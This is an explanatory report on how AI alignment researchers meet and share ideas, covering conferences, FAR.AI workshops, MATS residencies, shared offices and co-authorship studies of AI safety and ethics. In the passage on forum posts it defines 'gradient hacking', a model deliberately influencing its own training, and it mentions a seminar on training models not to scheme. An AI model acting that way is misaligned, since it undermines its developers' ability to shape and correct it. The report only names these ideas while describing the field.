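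The organisers then published nine papers as the conference's proceedings. *Proceedings of ILIAD* explains that they wanted to combine the speed of internet forums with the careful reading of academic journals. The first issue took about eight months, which they describe as "way too long". They had randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, and people often reviewed work outside their expertise. A badly matched reviewer can lose days and the author may get little useful advice, whereas a researcher badly matched in the Harvard lottery lost a few minutes beside a poster.

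For the second issue, the organisers planned to finish reviews within two months and pay about $200 for each useful one. They would post submissions publicly and accept unsolicited reviews. An editor may not know everyone who has thought about a problem, so an open invitation can reach reviewers the editor would have missed. A reviewer would also write a second abstract for each accepted paper to help readers decide whether to read it. This could spread ideas to people who had not attended the conference.

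The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place in August 2025. *Announcing ILIAD2* describes a programme led by participants, with more than 100 expected to attend. It also describes a plan to invite people with accepted papers to give featured talks, so part of the timetable would be settled in advance.

The proceedings are a poor measure of what the conferences produced. Papers for ODYSSEY were due on 25 June, two months before the conference began, so conversations there could not have inspired them. At best, they show what ideas people brought. The nine papers from 2024 could include work that began at ILIAD, but the organisers do not say whether any did. To find out, somebody would have to ask the authors where each idea came from, or check whether attendees began writing papers together in later years, as Campos and colleagues did for political science.

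Demand for the format seems to be growing. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* describes plans for a third conference of 150 to 200 people in August 2026, again with sessions that participants propose and lead.

### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI gives much more of its programme to invited speakers. Its workshop in San Diego on 1 and 2 December 2025 combined talks with breakout discussions and time for one-on-ones, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025). It took place just before NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so researchers already travelling there could easily attend. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that over 300 people came. Researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes gave most of the talks, and many talks lasted only a few minutes.

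More than 200 people attended the London workshop in March 2026. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes 34 talks over two days, on subjects from interpretability to European regulation. In one, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals have little connection with how developers train and use modern systems. He wanted theorists to work on topics practitioners care about and to make predictions that experiments can test. Steinhardt had made a similar complaint about MIRI's work. The London audience included both theorists and people who train models, so the theorists could hear the complaint in person and respond to it over lunch.

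The next workshop took place on 6 July 2026 in Seoul, alongside the machine learning conference ICML. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports nearly 200 attendees and summarises the talks in detail. FAR.AI's accounts of all three workshops cover what the speakers said, but give no numbers for connections, collaborations or later papers.

*My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer's account, gives a better idea of what attendees did between the talks in London. FAR.AI's application form had asked whom applicants hoped to meet, so some matching could begin before anyone arrived. Of the newcomer's colleagues on a Cambridge research fellowship who applied, only about 15% received an invitation. The newcomer thought this selectivity made people readier to trust a stranger, since everyone knew that the others had also been selected.

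The newcomer used the one-on-ones to ask many people the same question. Most researchers who want to find out what a model knows study its activations, the numbers it computes while handling a particular input. The newcomer asked why they did not study its weights, which stay the same whatever the input. Some defended activations and others saw drawbacks in both, but the most useful response was to ask what the newcomer was trying to find out. By booking a series of meetings, the newcomer learned where experts disagreed and that the question needed refining, whereas a single talk or chance encounter would have given only one opinion.

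*My First AI Safety Workshop* also describes conversations that began when somebody joined a one-on-one between two others because the topics overlapped. These would be hard to classify as scheduled or chance meetings, even in a survey that asked how people had met. The newcomer who wrote the account valued the talks as a quick overview of the field but found the conversations more useful. This is the view of one person, who had won a competitive place and was new enough to learn from almost anyone.

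Few other public accounts of such conversations exist, partly because of the workshops' own rules. In Seoul, everything people said at the venue or wrote on the event's platforms was off the record unless they agreed otherwise, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*. This rule probably makes researchers more willing to discuss unfinished work and talk frankly about their employers. It also means outsiders can learn little about the conversations around the talks, although recordings of many of the talks are on YouTube.

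## Alignment residencies and shared offices

People who have one good conversation at a two-day workshop then go home to different cities. A residency keeps people in the same place for weeks or months, and a shared office can do so for years. MATS, one of the largest residencies in AI safety, pairs people entering the field with experienced researchers. MATS (2026) counts more than 500 participants and over 100 mentors since late 2021. About three-quarters of participants stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months after the main programme.

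### A week at MATS

The latest MATS programme ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London and ended on 4 December 2026. Participants, now called fellows, normally spend 40 hours a week on research. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and stuck projects.

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, give enough detail about an earlier cohort of 63 to estimate how much contact was scheduled. The median participant spent two hours a week communicating with their mentor. Over ten weeks, MATS held 12 seminars, and the median participant went to four discussion groups of 60 to 90 minutes. If each seminar and each meeting with a research manager took an hour, somebody who went to every seminar had

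2 + 1 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 4.7 hours of scheduled contact a week

Most of the other 35 hours presumably went to research. Unscheduled contact is harder to count because it continues after work. Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and each week includes social events such as parties, film nights or hikes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that hosts some of the fellows, expects them to spend about a quarter of their time, or ten hours a week, collaborating or learning about other people's research. Some of that time is spent in meetings.

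Two fellows may have an unplanned conversation over dinner, but they are at the same table because mentors selected them and MATS housed them together. Most chance encounters at a residency depend on similar arrangements.

MATS has also arranged contact more directly, by assigning participants at random to weekly discussion groups on AI strategy in the winter of 2023–24. One participant said the groups led to conversations with people they would not otherwise have met. But 57% wanted fewer discussions, and one complained that the reading and discussion took about half a day. MATS decided to make the groups opt-in for later cohorts. That saves time, but people who keep to a small circle are probably the least likely to sign up.

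Visits to other offices worked less well when the visitors outnumbered the hosts. A lunch at one Berkeley office disappointed participants because there were so many of them for each person who worked there. A dinner at another office scored about a point higher than it did in the previous programme, when MATS held it on its own premises. Rocket and colleagues think the change of venue helped because more of the hosts' staff attended.

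### What alumni say they gained

MATS's most recent alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. An unsigned analysis of MATS's data counts the ways they thought the programme had helped them. Research or technical skills had the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The written summary of these results puts connections and résumés ahead of skills, which contradicts the counts.

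MATS's *Summer 2022* makes the stronger claim that alumni report that connections with peers had the largest impact on them years later. The 2025 counts give this little support, but the largest groups of respondents had taken part in 2024 and 2025, so their connections had not had years to have that effect.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey covered. Peers were rated the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value by 82% of respondents, compared with 72% for mentorship.

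A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni. If none of the non-respondents had met a collaborator, the share would fall from 63% to 29%. The true figure is probably between the two.

The programme had included about ten weeks of shared meals, but even among the respondents, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators. Some may have changed topics since the programme, and others may have met many people without finding a good match.

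Rocket and colleagues used a different method for the winter cohort, asking participants at the start and end of the programme how many AI safety professionals they could approach for advice and how many people they could approach about working together. The median increase was five for each question. Attendees at EA Global report about twice as many new connections after a weekend, but the comparison is unfair to MATS because EA Global's organisers ask people to count new connections directly, while MATS subtracts one rough estimate from another, and some participants reported a decrease. Many participants also went to EA Global in the Bay Area during the programme and rated it above every other networking event, so the conference may account for part of MATS's increase.

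### Why the surveys cannot credit chance contact

One of the 72 alumni said that the greatest benefit had been a better picture of the field, and called learning it "an osmosis process" that was hard to attribute to specific people. This person listed seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties as sources. Party conversations, unlike seminars, are mostly unscheduled, so even a respondent who remembers the benefit clearly may be unable to say how much of it came from scheduled meetings and how much from chance encounters.

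The answers about peers have the same problem. A peer may be a housemate or somebody assigned to the same project. In the winter of 2023–24, people applying to work with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda completed a two-week trial project in pairs, and the pairs he accepted continued their projects at MATS. A participant who met a collaborator this way would count towards the 63% without having met anyone by chance.

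Because MATS selected its participants, it is hard to attribute their new connections even to the programme as a whole. It accepted 15% of its 429 applicants that winter. Of those accepted, 24% said they would otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and 13% said they would have done it with another mentor. These people would have met some collaborators anyway. Remote participants reported smaller increases in connections, as expected if sharing a space matters, but only five people were remote throughout, and they missed the scheduled events in Berkeley as well as the dinners.

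MATS could better measure the effect of its whole programme by following the people it nearly admits. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). Those on the list who never got a place would be a reasonable comparison group. To isolate the effect of unscheduled contact, MATS would have to assign something like bedrooms or desks at random and see which neighbours later worked together. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports a cohort of 98 fellows, which makes 4,753 possible pairs, nearly as many as in the study of Scialog's small groups.

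In its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". It wants the new analyst to watch for selection effects and to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

### Shared offices in Berkeley and London

Many fellows move into a shared office after the main programme. Of the 36 people MATS accepted for its spring 2024 extension, 56% went to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and 11% worked from FAR.Labs in Berkeley. These offices rent or lend desks to several organisations and to independent researchers, and hold regular talks for everyone.

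Constellation, also in Berkeley, is a nonprofit research centre that hosts over 200 researchers and organisations, according to its invitation to a day of talks there. It runs a weekly seminar with guest speakers and brings in senior decision-makers to learn about the risks of AI. At the day of talks, every session was optional, and the organisers left time for one-on-ones and for working alongside others.

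Constellation writes that some papers "only exist because their authors met" at its shared office, and that others improved because people working on related problems helped each other. It lists four papers, including one on how language models pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, but does not say which began with a meeting at the office. It would be easy to check by asking the authors how they met. Constellation also quotes Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who credits conversations there with shaping his views on which safety problems matter most.

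*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's account of two weeks at ARC, which has its office inside Constellation. The physicist relied on meals to meet people, and deliberately sat at different tables to meet as many as possible. According to the account, the building's 15 to 20 safety organisations help the "cross-pollination of ideas", but it gives no example of an idea that spread between them. The visit came about after the physicist talked to an ARC affiliate at a workshop, then took him to dinner when he came to Yale to give a talk, and was invited at the end of the evening.

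LISA opened in September 2023. Its early tenants included Apollo Research, which began at MATS, and several training programmes, according to LISA's announcement. LISA says in its strategy overview that its talks, discussion groups and hackathons support collaboration. MATS staff started a weekly series of short talks at LISA, which later took it over, according to MATS's review of the spring 2024 extension.

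LISA's evidence is mostly testimonials. In LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, a MATS participant describes making progress on a major project with several other members. The same person complains that LISA's high fees deter many people and so limit the network. Testimonials that an office collects about itself are a poor guide to the average member's experience, but the complaint is more informative because LISA had no reason to invite it.

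FAR.Labs is a shared office that belongs to FAR.AI, which also runs the Alignment Workshops. The office had 40 active members by December 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). FAR.AI hopes that putting organisations with different strengths in one office will speed up progress. Its weekly seminar, listed in *FAR Seminar*, has covered subjects from singular learning theory to whether developers can train models not to scheme. The membership figure and list of speakers show that people want to use the office, but they don't show whether it changes their research.

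### Lighthaven

Lighthaven, where ILIAD took place, is a former hotel in Berkeley with six buildings, an outdoor event space, a library and many common areas. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, renovated it as a venue for events and programmes. MATS used the whole site as office and housing in the winter of 2023–24.

Participants liked the office. Of the 56 who commented on its atmosphere, 47 thought the balance between cosy and professional was right, and 8 wanted something more like an ordinary office. But relative to the rest of the programme, participants did not rate the office noticeably higher than earlier cohorts had rated theirs.

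Some mentors found it hard to work at Lighthaven. One called it "good for informal interactions; not great for work". Another was less productive there than at Constellation, mostly because of interruptions in a public area. A third had to hold scheduled meetings with participants on a couch, with no table, because there were too few private rooms.

### Why the Lightcone Offices closed

Before Lighthaven, Lightcone ran a more conventional shared office. The Lightcone Offices opened in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk, effective altruism and related subjects. More than 100 people had nearly permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the offices at some point. Lightcone put the total cost at about $3 million, or up to $30,000 for each person with regular access.

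Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who led the project, announced in January 2023 that it would close that March. Lightcone later published their reasons. Habryka had assumed that the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it do more would be good. He had been losing confidence in this for some time, and lost more when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. FTX's leaders turned out to have committed fraud, and its charitable fund had supported Lightcone and many related projects.

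His doubts extended to alignment research. He thought some of it had made AI products easier to sell and so drawn investment into the race to build more powerful systems. He also thought people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding the leading AI companies. An office that made the community more productive would add to any harm it was doing.

Pace's reasons had more to do with the office itself. He found it hard to experiment with, because offering people desks mostly meant agreeing not to interfere with them. He also thought that members did little to help each other grow, and that few new projects came from collaborations there, except between people who had known each other for a long time.

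That last observation counts against Constellation's claim about papers, but it is one person's impression of one office. It may also have been made too early, since laboratories at Jussieu took at least two years to start collaborating more with new neighbours, and the Lightcone Offices lasted about 19 months. Before the offices closed, Pace interviewed the heads of three resident organisations and 13 other members, and learned of benefits he had not known about. One of those organisations, FAR.AI, had its own shared office by the end of the year.

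### Whether a busy office amplifies what people already believe

The closure raises an objection to shared offices in general. If an office helps people do more of what they already believe in, its value depends on whether they are right. The amount of collaboration would then be a poor measure of success, because people can also work together productively on mistaken ideas.

A busy office may also make mistakes harder to notice. Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers had told him they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from the community. He was unsure whether their work had improved. People who were unhappy there were also more likely to leave and to tell him so. Still, the reports fit the experiments in which groups in constant contact all followed the same path.

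How an office chooses its members could add to the problem. Pace said that during the last year he had relied heavily on whether people had good standing in the community, such as major funding or a wide readership. Habryka gave in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but socially awkward, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake. This is the most convincing part of the objection, because people who disagree with a community's main assumptions are less likely to have its funding or approval. An office that selects for these will tend to exclude the community's critics before any conversations take place there.

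In early 2025, a reader asked why Lightcone was now prioritising Lighthaven if the offices might have been harmful. Lightcone replied that Lighthaven mostly hosts programmes, supports only 10 to 20 permanent residents, and holds large events for people from neighbouring communities. It also charges for most things, which Lightcone believes makes people less likely to flatter their hosts. The changing mix of visitors is a sensible answer to the worry about isolation. Charging is a more doubtful remedy, since LISA's fees seem to have kept people out, and newcomers and critics without grants are probably the least able to pay.

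Constellation says in its invitation that it values "thoughtful critics and varied perspectives". According to Constellation, one of its staff works on links between parts of the field. Another founded a conference for people who disagree about the future of AI. The visiting physicist found the conversations there open. But the day of talks was only for invited researchers from leading AI companies and some independent organisations, so critics who think the whole approach is wrong would have had trouble getting in.

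Funders justify the offices differently. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has supported LISA more than once, credits it with empowering the London AI safety community and providing infrastructure. It classes the grants as building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. This is a good reason to fund an office if the field is heading in a useful direction, which Habryka no longer assumed.

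MATS addresses the objection more directly, through its choice of mentors. Rocket and colleagues point out that a programme with about 60 participants could unintentionally steer a field of roughly 500 technical researchers if too many mentors favoured one style of work. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of participants' final presentations were about interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce that share and add mentors in AI governance. A wider range of mentors gives participants more to disagree about over dinner, although MATS still chooses which views are represented.

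## How ideas cross between alignment subfields

MATS can seat an interpretability researcher beside a governance researcher at dinner, but most people who could use each other's ideas never share a building. Published papers can also show whether groups are in contact, because they record who has worked with whom. The boundary with the most data is between AI safety and AI ethics, which is probably wider than the boundaries between alignment subfields and so is an imperfect guide to them.

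### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve computer science conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then asked a language model whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by its keywords:

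score = safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. For example, a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scored 0.75 and counted as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Authors got their labels the same way, from all their papers together.

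Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of links stay within one community, which is their homophily figure.

### A network of six authors

Homophily here is the share of co-authorship links that join people in the same group. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cal work on safety, and Dee, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Everyone has written with both colleagues in their own group, which makes six links. Cal and Dee have also written a paper together, which is the seventh link. Homophily is therefore 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.

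Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher stay within safety, so that group's figure is 75%. This is lower than the overall figure because the link between Cal and Dee counts against both groups but only once in the total. The real network has the same pattern, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

The shortest path between two people is the smallest number of links that connects them. It is one link from Cal to Dee, two from Ana to Dee and three from Ana to Fay. Across all nine pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, the average is

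(1 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 3) ÷ 9 = 2.3 links

It is 1 within each group. All nine paths between the groups run through Cal and Dee, so the groups would lose contact if either left.

For the real network, Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of pairs that a given number of links could connect.

| Maximum number of links | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
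| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, so the two communities are farther apart than chance would make them. But five links connect even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, so part of the apparent gap between the fields comes from ethics researchers being loosely connected to each other.

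Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the table behind this claim counts authors instead of papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 86.4% with the labels shuffled.

In the six-author network, for example, Cal or Dee would still be on seven of the nine paths between the groups if Ana and Fay swapped labels, because Cal and Dee are in the middle of the network whatever anyone studies. The few well-connected people who hold safety and ethics together would do the same for almost any two groups drawn from these authors.

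### How far to trust the labels

The safety keywords include words as general as "testing" and "validation". A study of bias in hiring software could therefore count as a mixed paper just for mentioning testing. This may be one reason 51% of the authors in the network count as mixed.

It is unclear how mixed authors were counted in the main result. The three homophily figures are consistent only if the calculation used two groups, with no third for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller may have left out mixed authors' links or assigned each of these authors to the nearer side. Either way, the 83.1% figure provides little information about the people most likely to carry ideas between subfields.

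As an outside check on Roytburg and Miller's labels, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify papers from many of the same conferences. For the 4,317 papers in both datasets, the new classification agreed with 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, and put most research on robustness in a separate class. So much of the "safety" in the 83.1% is general work on making models reliable, and some of the researchers who do it may not consider themselves part of the AI safety community.

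Two other choices limit the map. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, papers posted online without waiting for peer review, partly to avoid counting the same work twice. They also dropped authors with a single paper, which removed 78% of the people, including most newcomers. A student who wrote one paper with a safety group and then left would not appear, even if she took the group's methods with her.

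Roytburg and Miller partly blame separate conferences for the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro's figures make that doubtful, because 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the same seven large conferences that published 97.1% of safety papers. Researchers from the two communities therefore already have many chances to meet, though at events with thousands of papers, sharing a conference may do little to bring any particular pair together.

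### The authors of 200 well-known papers

A second map is more encouraging. For *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of doctoral students in social science chose 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand. They started with landmark papers, followed prominent researchers and checked their choices against four reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of these authors were all linked to one another through chains of co-authors.

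The students also measured betweenness centrality, which is how often somebody lies on the shortest path between two other people. In the six-author network, Cal and Dee would score highest. Fewer than 10% of the real authors had given different affiliations on different papers, but these people made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Most had changed jobs mid-career, often between universities and companies. Ideas may therefore cross between institutions when a researcher moves, without anyone having to meet a stranger.

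Part of that result reflects how many papers people have, though, because only somebody with at least two papers in the collection can have listed two affiliations, and people with more papers also tend to lie on more paths.

Readers criticised the sample when the students posted the map online for comments. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection. The same reader suggested that universities might look central because training programmes borrow mentors from them, and the students agreed to check. Another objected that a collection built from reading lists shows what a few communities consider essential. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picked it, and that they planned to compare theirs with a larger one.

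Long author lists are also a problem. Papers have at least nine authors on average, and the map links every pair of authors on a paper, so a single report with 60 authors links 60 people who may hardly have spoken. The students gave less weight to links from papers with many authors, but even a very weak link puts someone in the main component.

The two maps are compatible because one chain of co-authors is enough to connect two communities, even if so few of their links cross that homophily is high. In the six-author network, everyone is in one connected component, but 86% of links stay within a group. The maps also divide people differently. The students compared universities, companies and nonprofits, and a safety researcher can move from a university to a company without co-writing a paper with anyone in AI ethics.

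### Shared problems as bridges

Co-authorship does not show whether two groups are working on the same problem. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the contents of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Their safety papers include preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which partly fills the gap in Roytburg and Miller's data. A language model rated how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both.

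By these ratings, 95.4% of papers were "disengaged". Another 72 combined the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions in any depth, 32 attacked the other field, and 59 engaged with disagreements while working on a common problem, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. The share of disengaged papers is less worrying than it sounds, since a paper on detecting outliers in data has little reason to discuss the politics of AI. The counts for the smaller categories are approximate, because the researchers' own ratings of 272 papers at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers.

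Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for building bridges around shared problems without first merging the communities or reconciling their values. Both fields want to understand how models reach their outputs, and both distrust many of the benchmarks that developers use. They overlap most directly on the question of which values AI systems should follow. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, as did 31% of papers that attacked the other field, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Shared problems can therefore lead to conflict as well as collaboration.

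Another candidate is the side effects of safeguards. Silva and Oduro list several papers which found that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, harmed people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These papers presented their findings as ethics research. Of the 254 papers on race that Silva and Oduro identified, only three described the harm in terms of safety. Engineers who build such filters could use these results, but might never find them by searching for work on AI safety.

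Conference talks rarely spread ideas to people in distant fields. A shared problem might help by giving the two sides more to talk about, though this is still only a hope. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect shared problems to eventually connect the communities, but they studied papers and did not test whether working on a shared problem led anyone to a collaborator.

### Forum posts and preprints

Alignment researchers also exchange ideas in writing, without meeting. Besides preprints, they use LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints. They used software to group these texts by wording into five clusters, which they labelled themselves. Theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints, so someone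 who reads only one of the two will miss most of the work in some subfields.

The largest cluster, on the conceptual foundations of alignment, contained 31% of the items. In Silva and Oduro's conference data, which run to 2025, agent foundations accounts for 37 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.7%. The periods and definitions differ, but maps based on conference papers clearly leave out a lot of theory.

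Some people write for several of these audiences. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Paul Christiano was among them in two. Authors like these can carry an idea between subfields by themselves. However, the clustering software sorts by wording, so it may also have split one line of thought between clusters.

Some terms from forum posts reach later papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) credits a LessWrong post from October 2019 with coining "gradient hacking", the idea that a model might deliberately influence its own training. The citation doesn't show whether the people who cited the post first read the term there or heard it from a colleague over lunch.

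Research practices seem to spread less easily than terms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined a pilot sample of papers for worst-case evaluation, which means testing a method under the most unfavourable conditions. None of the sampled papers on mechanistic interpretability or on training models with human feedback did this, and the practice appeared in only a few other groups.

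Researchers can miss older work too. A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training, and researchers in automatic evaluation have worked on similar tools, called metrics, for years. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62.2% of citations in reward-model papers were to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on evaluation metrics. That may mean that reward-model researchers overlook useful earlier work, but a fast-moving subject would produce the same pattern.

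### How researchers find the work they use

*Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports answers that 22 researchers gave in 2022. About half published mainly on the Alignment Forum. Several valued conversation highly but spent little time on it. One spent perhaps 5% of the week talking to knowledgeable people, and explained that "ideas bounce around and change form unpredictably". Another called discussing ideas the most valuable activity, but lacked a network and spent less than 2% of their time on it.

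Respondents often used reading and conversation for different purposes. One took short prompts from conversations to expand later in notes and forum posts. Another learned little from reading unless the subject was already on their mind. A third read the leading theorists, then tried out their arguments on people nearby. In these accounts, a meeting often matters because of what somebody reads or writes before or after it, so a survey that asks people to credit either reading or conversation will get a poor answer.

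One respondent wanted help finding out whether somebody had already had the same idea "but with different names for everything". The same problem keeps engineers from finding the toxicity papers they could use. People who guide others through the literature help, but they can stop doing it. In the discussion *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment*, one forum user recommended a well-known alignment newsletter, and another replied that it seemed to have stopped in July 2022.

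Language models should be good at recognising the same idea under different names, and they are far better at it now than when the 22 researchers answered. There is evidence that people use AI search, but nobody appears to have measured whether it helps alignment researchers find relevant work faster or leads them to other subfields. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes experiments in which four AI "librarian" agents surveyed earlier methods before five other agents began proposing new ones, but no comparison isolates how much work the survey saved.

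Easier search could also narrow what people read. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) simulates a literature in which language models write the papers and choose the references, and reports a "citation monoculture" across models. If researchers in every subfield relied on tools that favor the same papers, they might all find those papers quickly and miss the same others.

### A dataset passed on in the comments

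Detailed accounts of how an idea spread from one alignment subfield to another are hard to find. The best-documented case here is more modest. A dataset passed between someone working with preprints and someone working with forum posts, and a LessWrong post and its comments record the exchange. The post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, is by a former trader who was new to AI safety and had trouble finding relevant papers and data. It describes a searchable database of nearly 4,000 papers that the trader built with Anthropic's model Claude.

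| Step | How it happened |
|---|---|
| The trader asked Claude for safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers | Deliberate search |
| The trader collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude picked out and read the relevant ones | Deliberate search and AI reading |
| The trader published the database and invited readers to add missing papers | Planned writing, for readers the trader had not chosen |
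| Readers objected that forum posts were missing, and mentioned an existing dataset that included them | Unplanned contact, in writing |
| The trader began using that dataset to add forum posts | Reading and reuse |

None of these steps was a scheduled meeting. The useful contact was closest to a chance encounter, although the trader had made it much more likely by publishing unfinished work where people with similar interests would see it. One reader was working on the older dataset, had been considering a similar project, and wanted to reuse the trader's list of papers.

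The trader found the finished database helpful for planning new projects, though this is one user's opinion of their own tool. The comments give some reason for caution about AI search, because the trader had asked Claude for existing lists at the start but began building on this dataset only after people who knew about it mentioned it.

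## Choosing formats for workshops, residencies and gatherings

OBSSR's *The Future of Scientific Conferencing* summarises a 2024 workshop held by an office of the US National Institutes of Health. It advises organisers to fit an event's format to its aims and to rank the aims when they conflict. Three common aims for alignment events are spreading finished results, starting collaborations between strangers and linking distant subfields. The table rates how well four formats serve each aim. "Mixed sessions" are short talks followed by discussion among people from several subfields.

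| Format | Finished results | Strangers collaborating | Distant subfields | Work for organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked one-on-ones | Slow, one listener at a time | Plausible, but only surveys support it | Weak, unless somebody suggests the partner | An app and some tables |
| Assigned groups of three or four | Poor fit | Good evidence, from events that offered grants | Promising, little evidence | A survey and a day or so of planning |
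| Mixed sessions | Good evidence for talks close to the listener's work | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Finding speakers and topics |
| Free time | Hardly measured | Indirect evidence | Weak, since people drift towards friends | Almost none |

The main cost is the same for every format. Each half-hour of a 60-person event takes 30 hours of researchers' time.

### Spreading finished results

Talks are the best-supported way to spread results, but their effect is small. If all 60 people at a workshop had marked a talk as interesting, the chance to hear it would add about 0.9 citations within two years, at the rates from Confer (60 × 1.5%). If nobody had marked it, the gain would be 0.3. A fifteen-minute talk takes 15 hours of the audience's combined time, so a small workshop should keep talks for results that many participants could use and circulate the rest in writing.

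Larger events can get more out of the same talks by avoiding clashes. Separating two talks that the same person wants to hear raises her chance of citing each paper by 0.75 percentage points, so removing 100 such clashes would produce about 1.5 extra citations. The gain is modest, but software can do most of the scheduling.

Organisers first need to know what people want to hear. *Attendee-Sourcing* (Bhardwaj, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes how, in 2014, the CHI conference released its accepted papers on Confer 45 days before it published the schedule. In that time 347 attendees marked 7,228 preferences. CHI had also asked authors to choose from lists of about 20 papers similar to their own, and 634 authors marked 3,869. The authors' answers were better for grouping papers into sessions, but attendees could pick any paper in the programme.

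For an online seminar series, time zones matter as much as scheduling clashes. *Scheduling Virtual Conferences Fairly* (2022) multiplies each person's interest in a talk by the chance that they are free at a given hour, then adds up the results to predict attendance. A computer can quickly find the schedule with the highest total. The organiser should still check who loses from that schedule, because it may put every talk in the middle of the night for a few participants in Asia.

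### Starting collaborations between strangers

Assigned small groups have the best evidence for this aim, and they also use time well. In half an hour, each member of a group of four can speak for seven and a half minutes and hear each of the other three for as long. Two fifteen-minute one-on-ones give the same listening time per partner, but only two partners. At a 60-person event, groups of four bring together 90 pairs of people in that half-hour, compared with 60 for one-on-ones. One-on-ones are more useful afterwards, when two people have found something to discuss in detail.

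Organisers might also consider which three people would make a team. Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, studied which trios wrote proposals together at four Scialog conferences. Half an hour together in a group of three was associated with 22 times the odds of forming a team, while the same amount of contact between only two of the three was associated with 2.4 times the odds. The baseline was about one in 20,000, so even the higher odds were only about one in 900. Only 52 of nearly 114,000 possible trios formed teams, and Zajdela and Landry say their results are not causal evidence.

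Many promising conversations end when the event does. For *Utilizing the Un-Meeting model to advance innovative translational and team science* (2023), Augustine, Steele and colleagues surveyed people who attended a one-day unconference on the opioid crisis. Of the 40 people who answered the first survey, 38 had made new connections, 31 had new research ideas and 17 had identified next steps. Six months later, two of the 26 people who replied reported working on a joint paper or funding application. *Evaluation of a Virtual Networking Event for Emerging Women Leaders* found that 11 of 24 respondents had not contacted anyone again within three months of a virtual networking event for women in global health.

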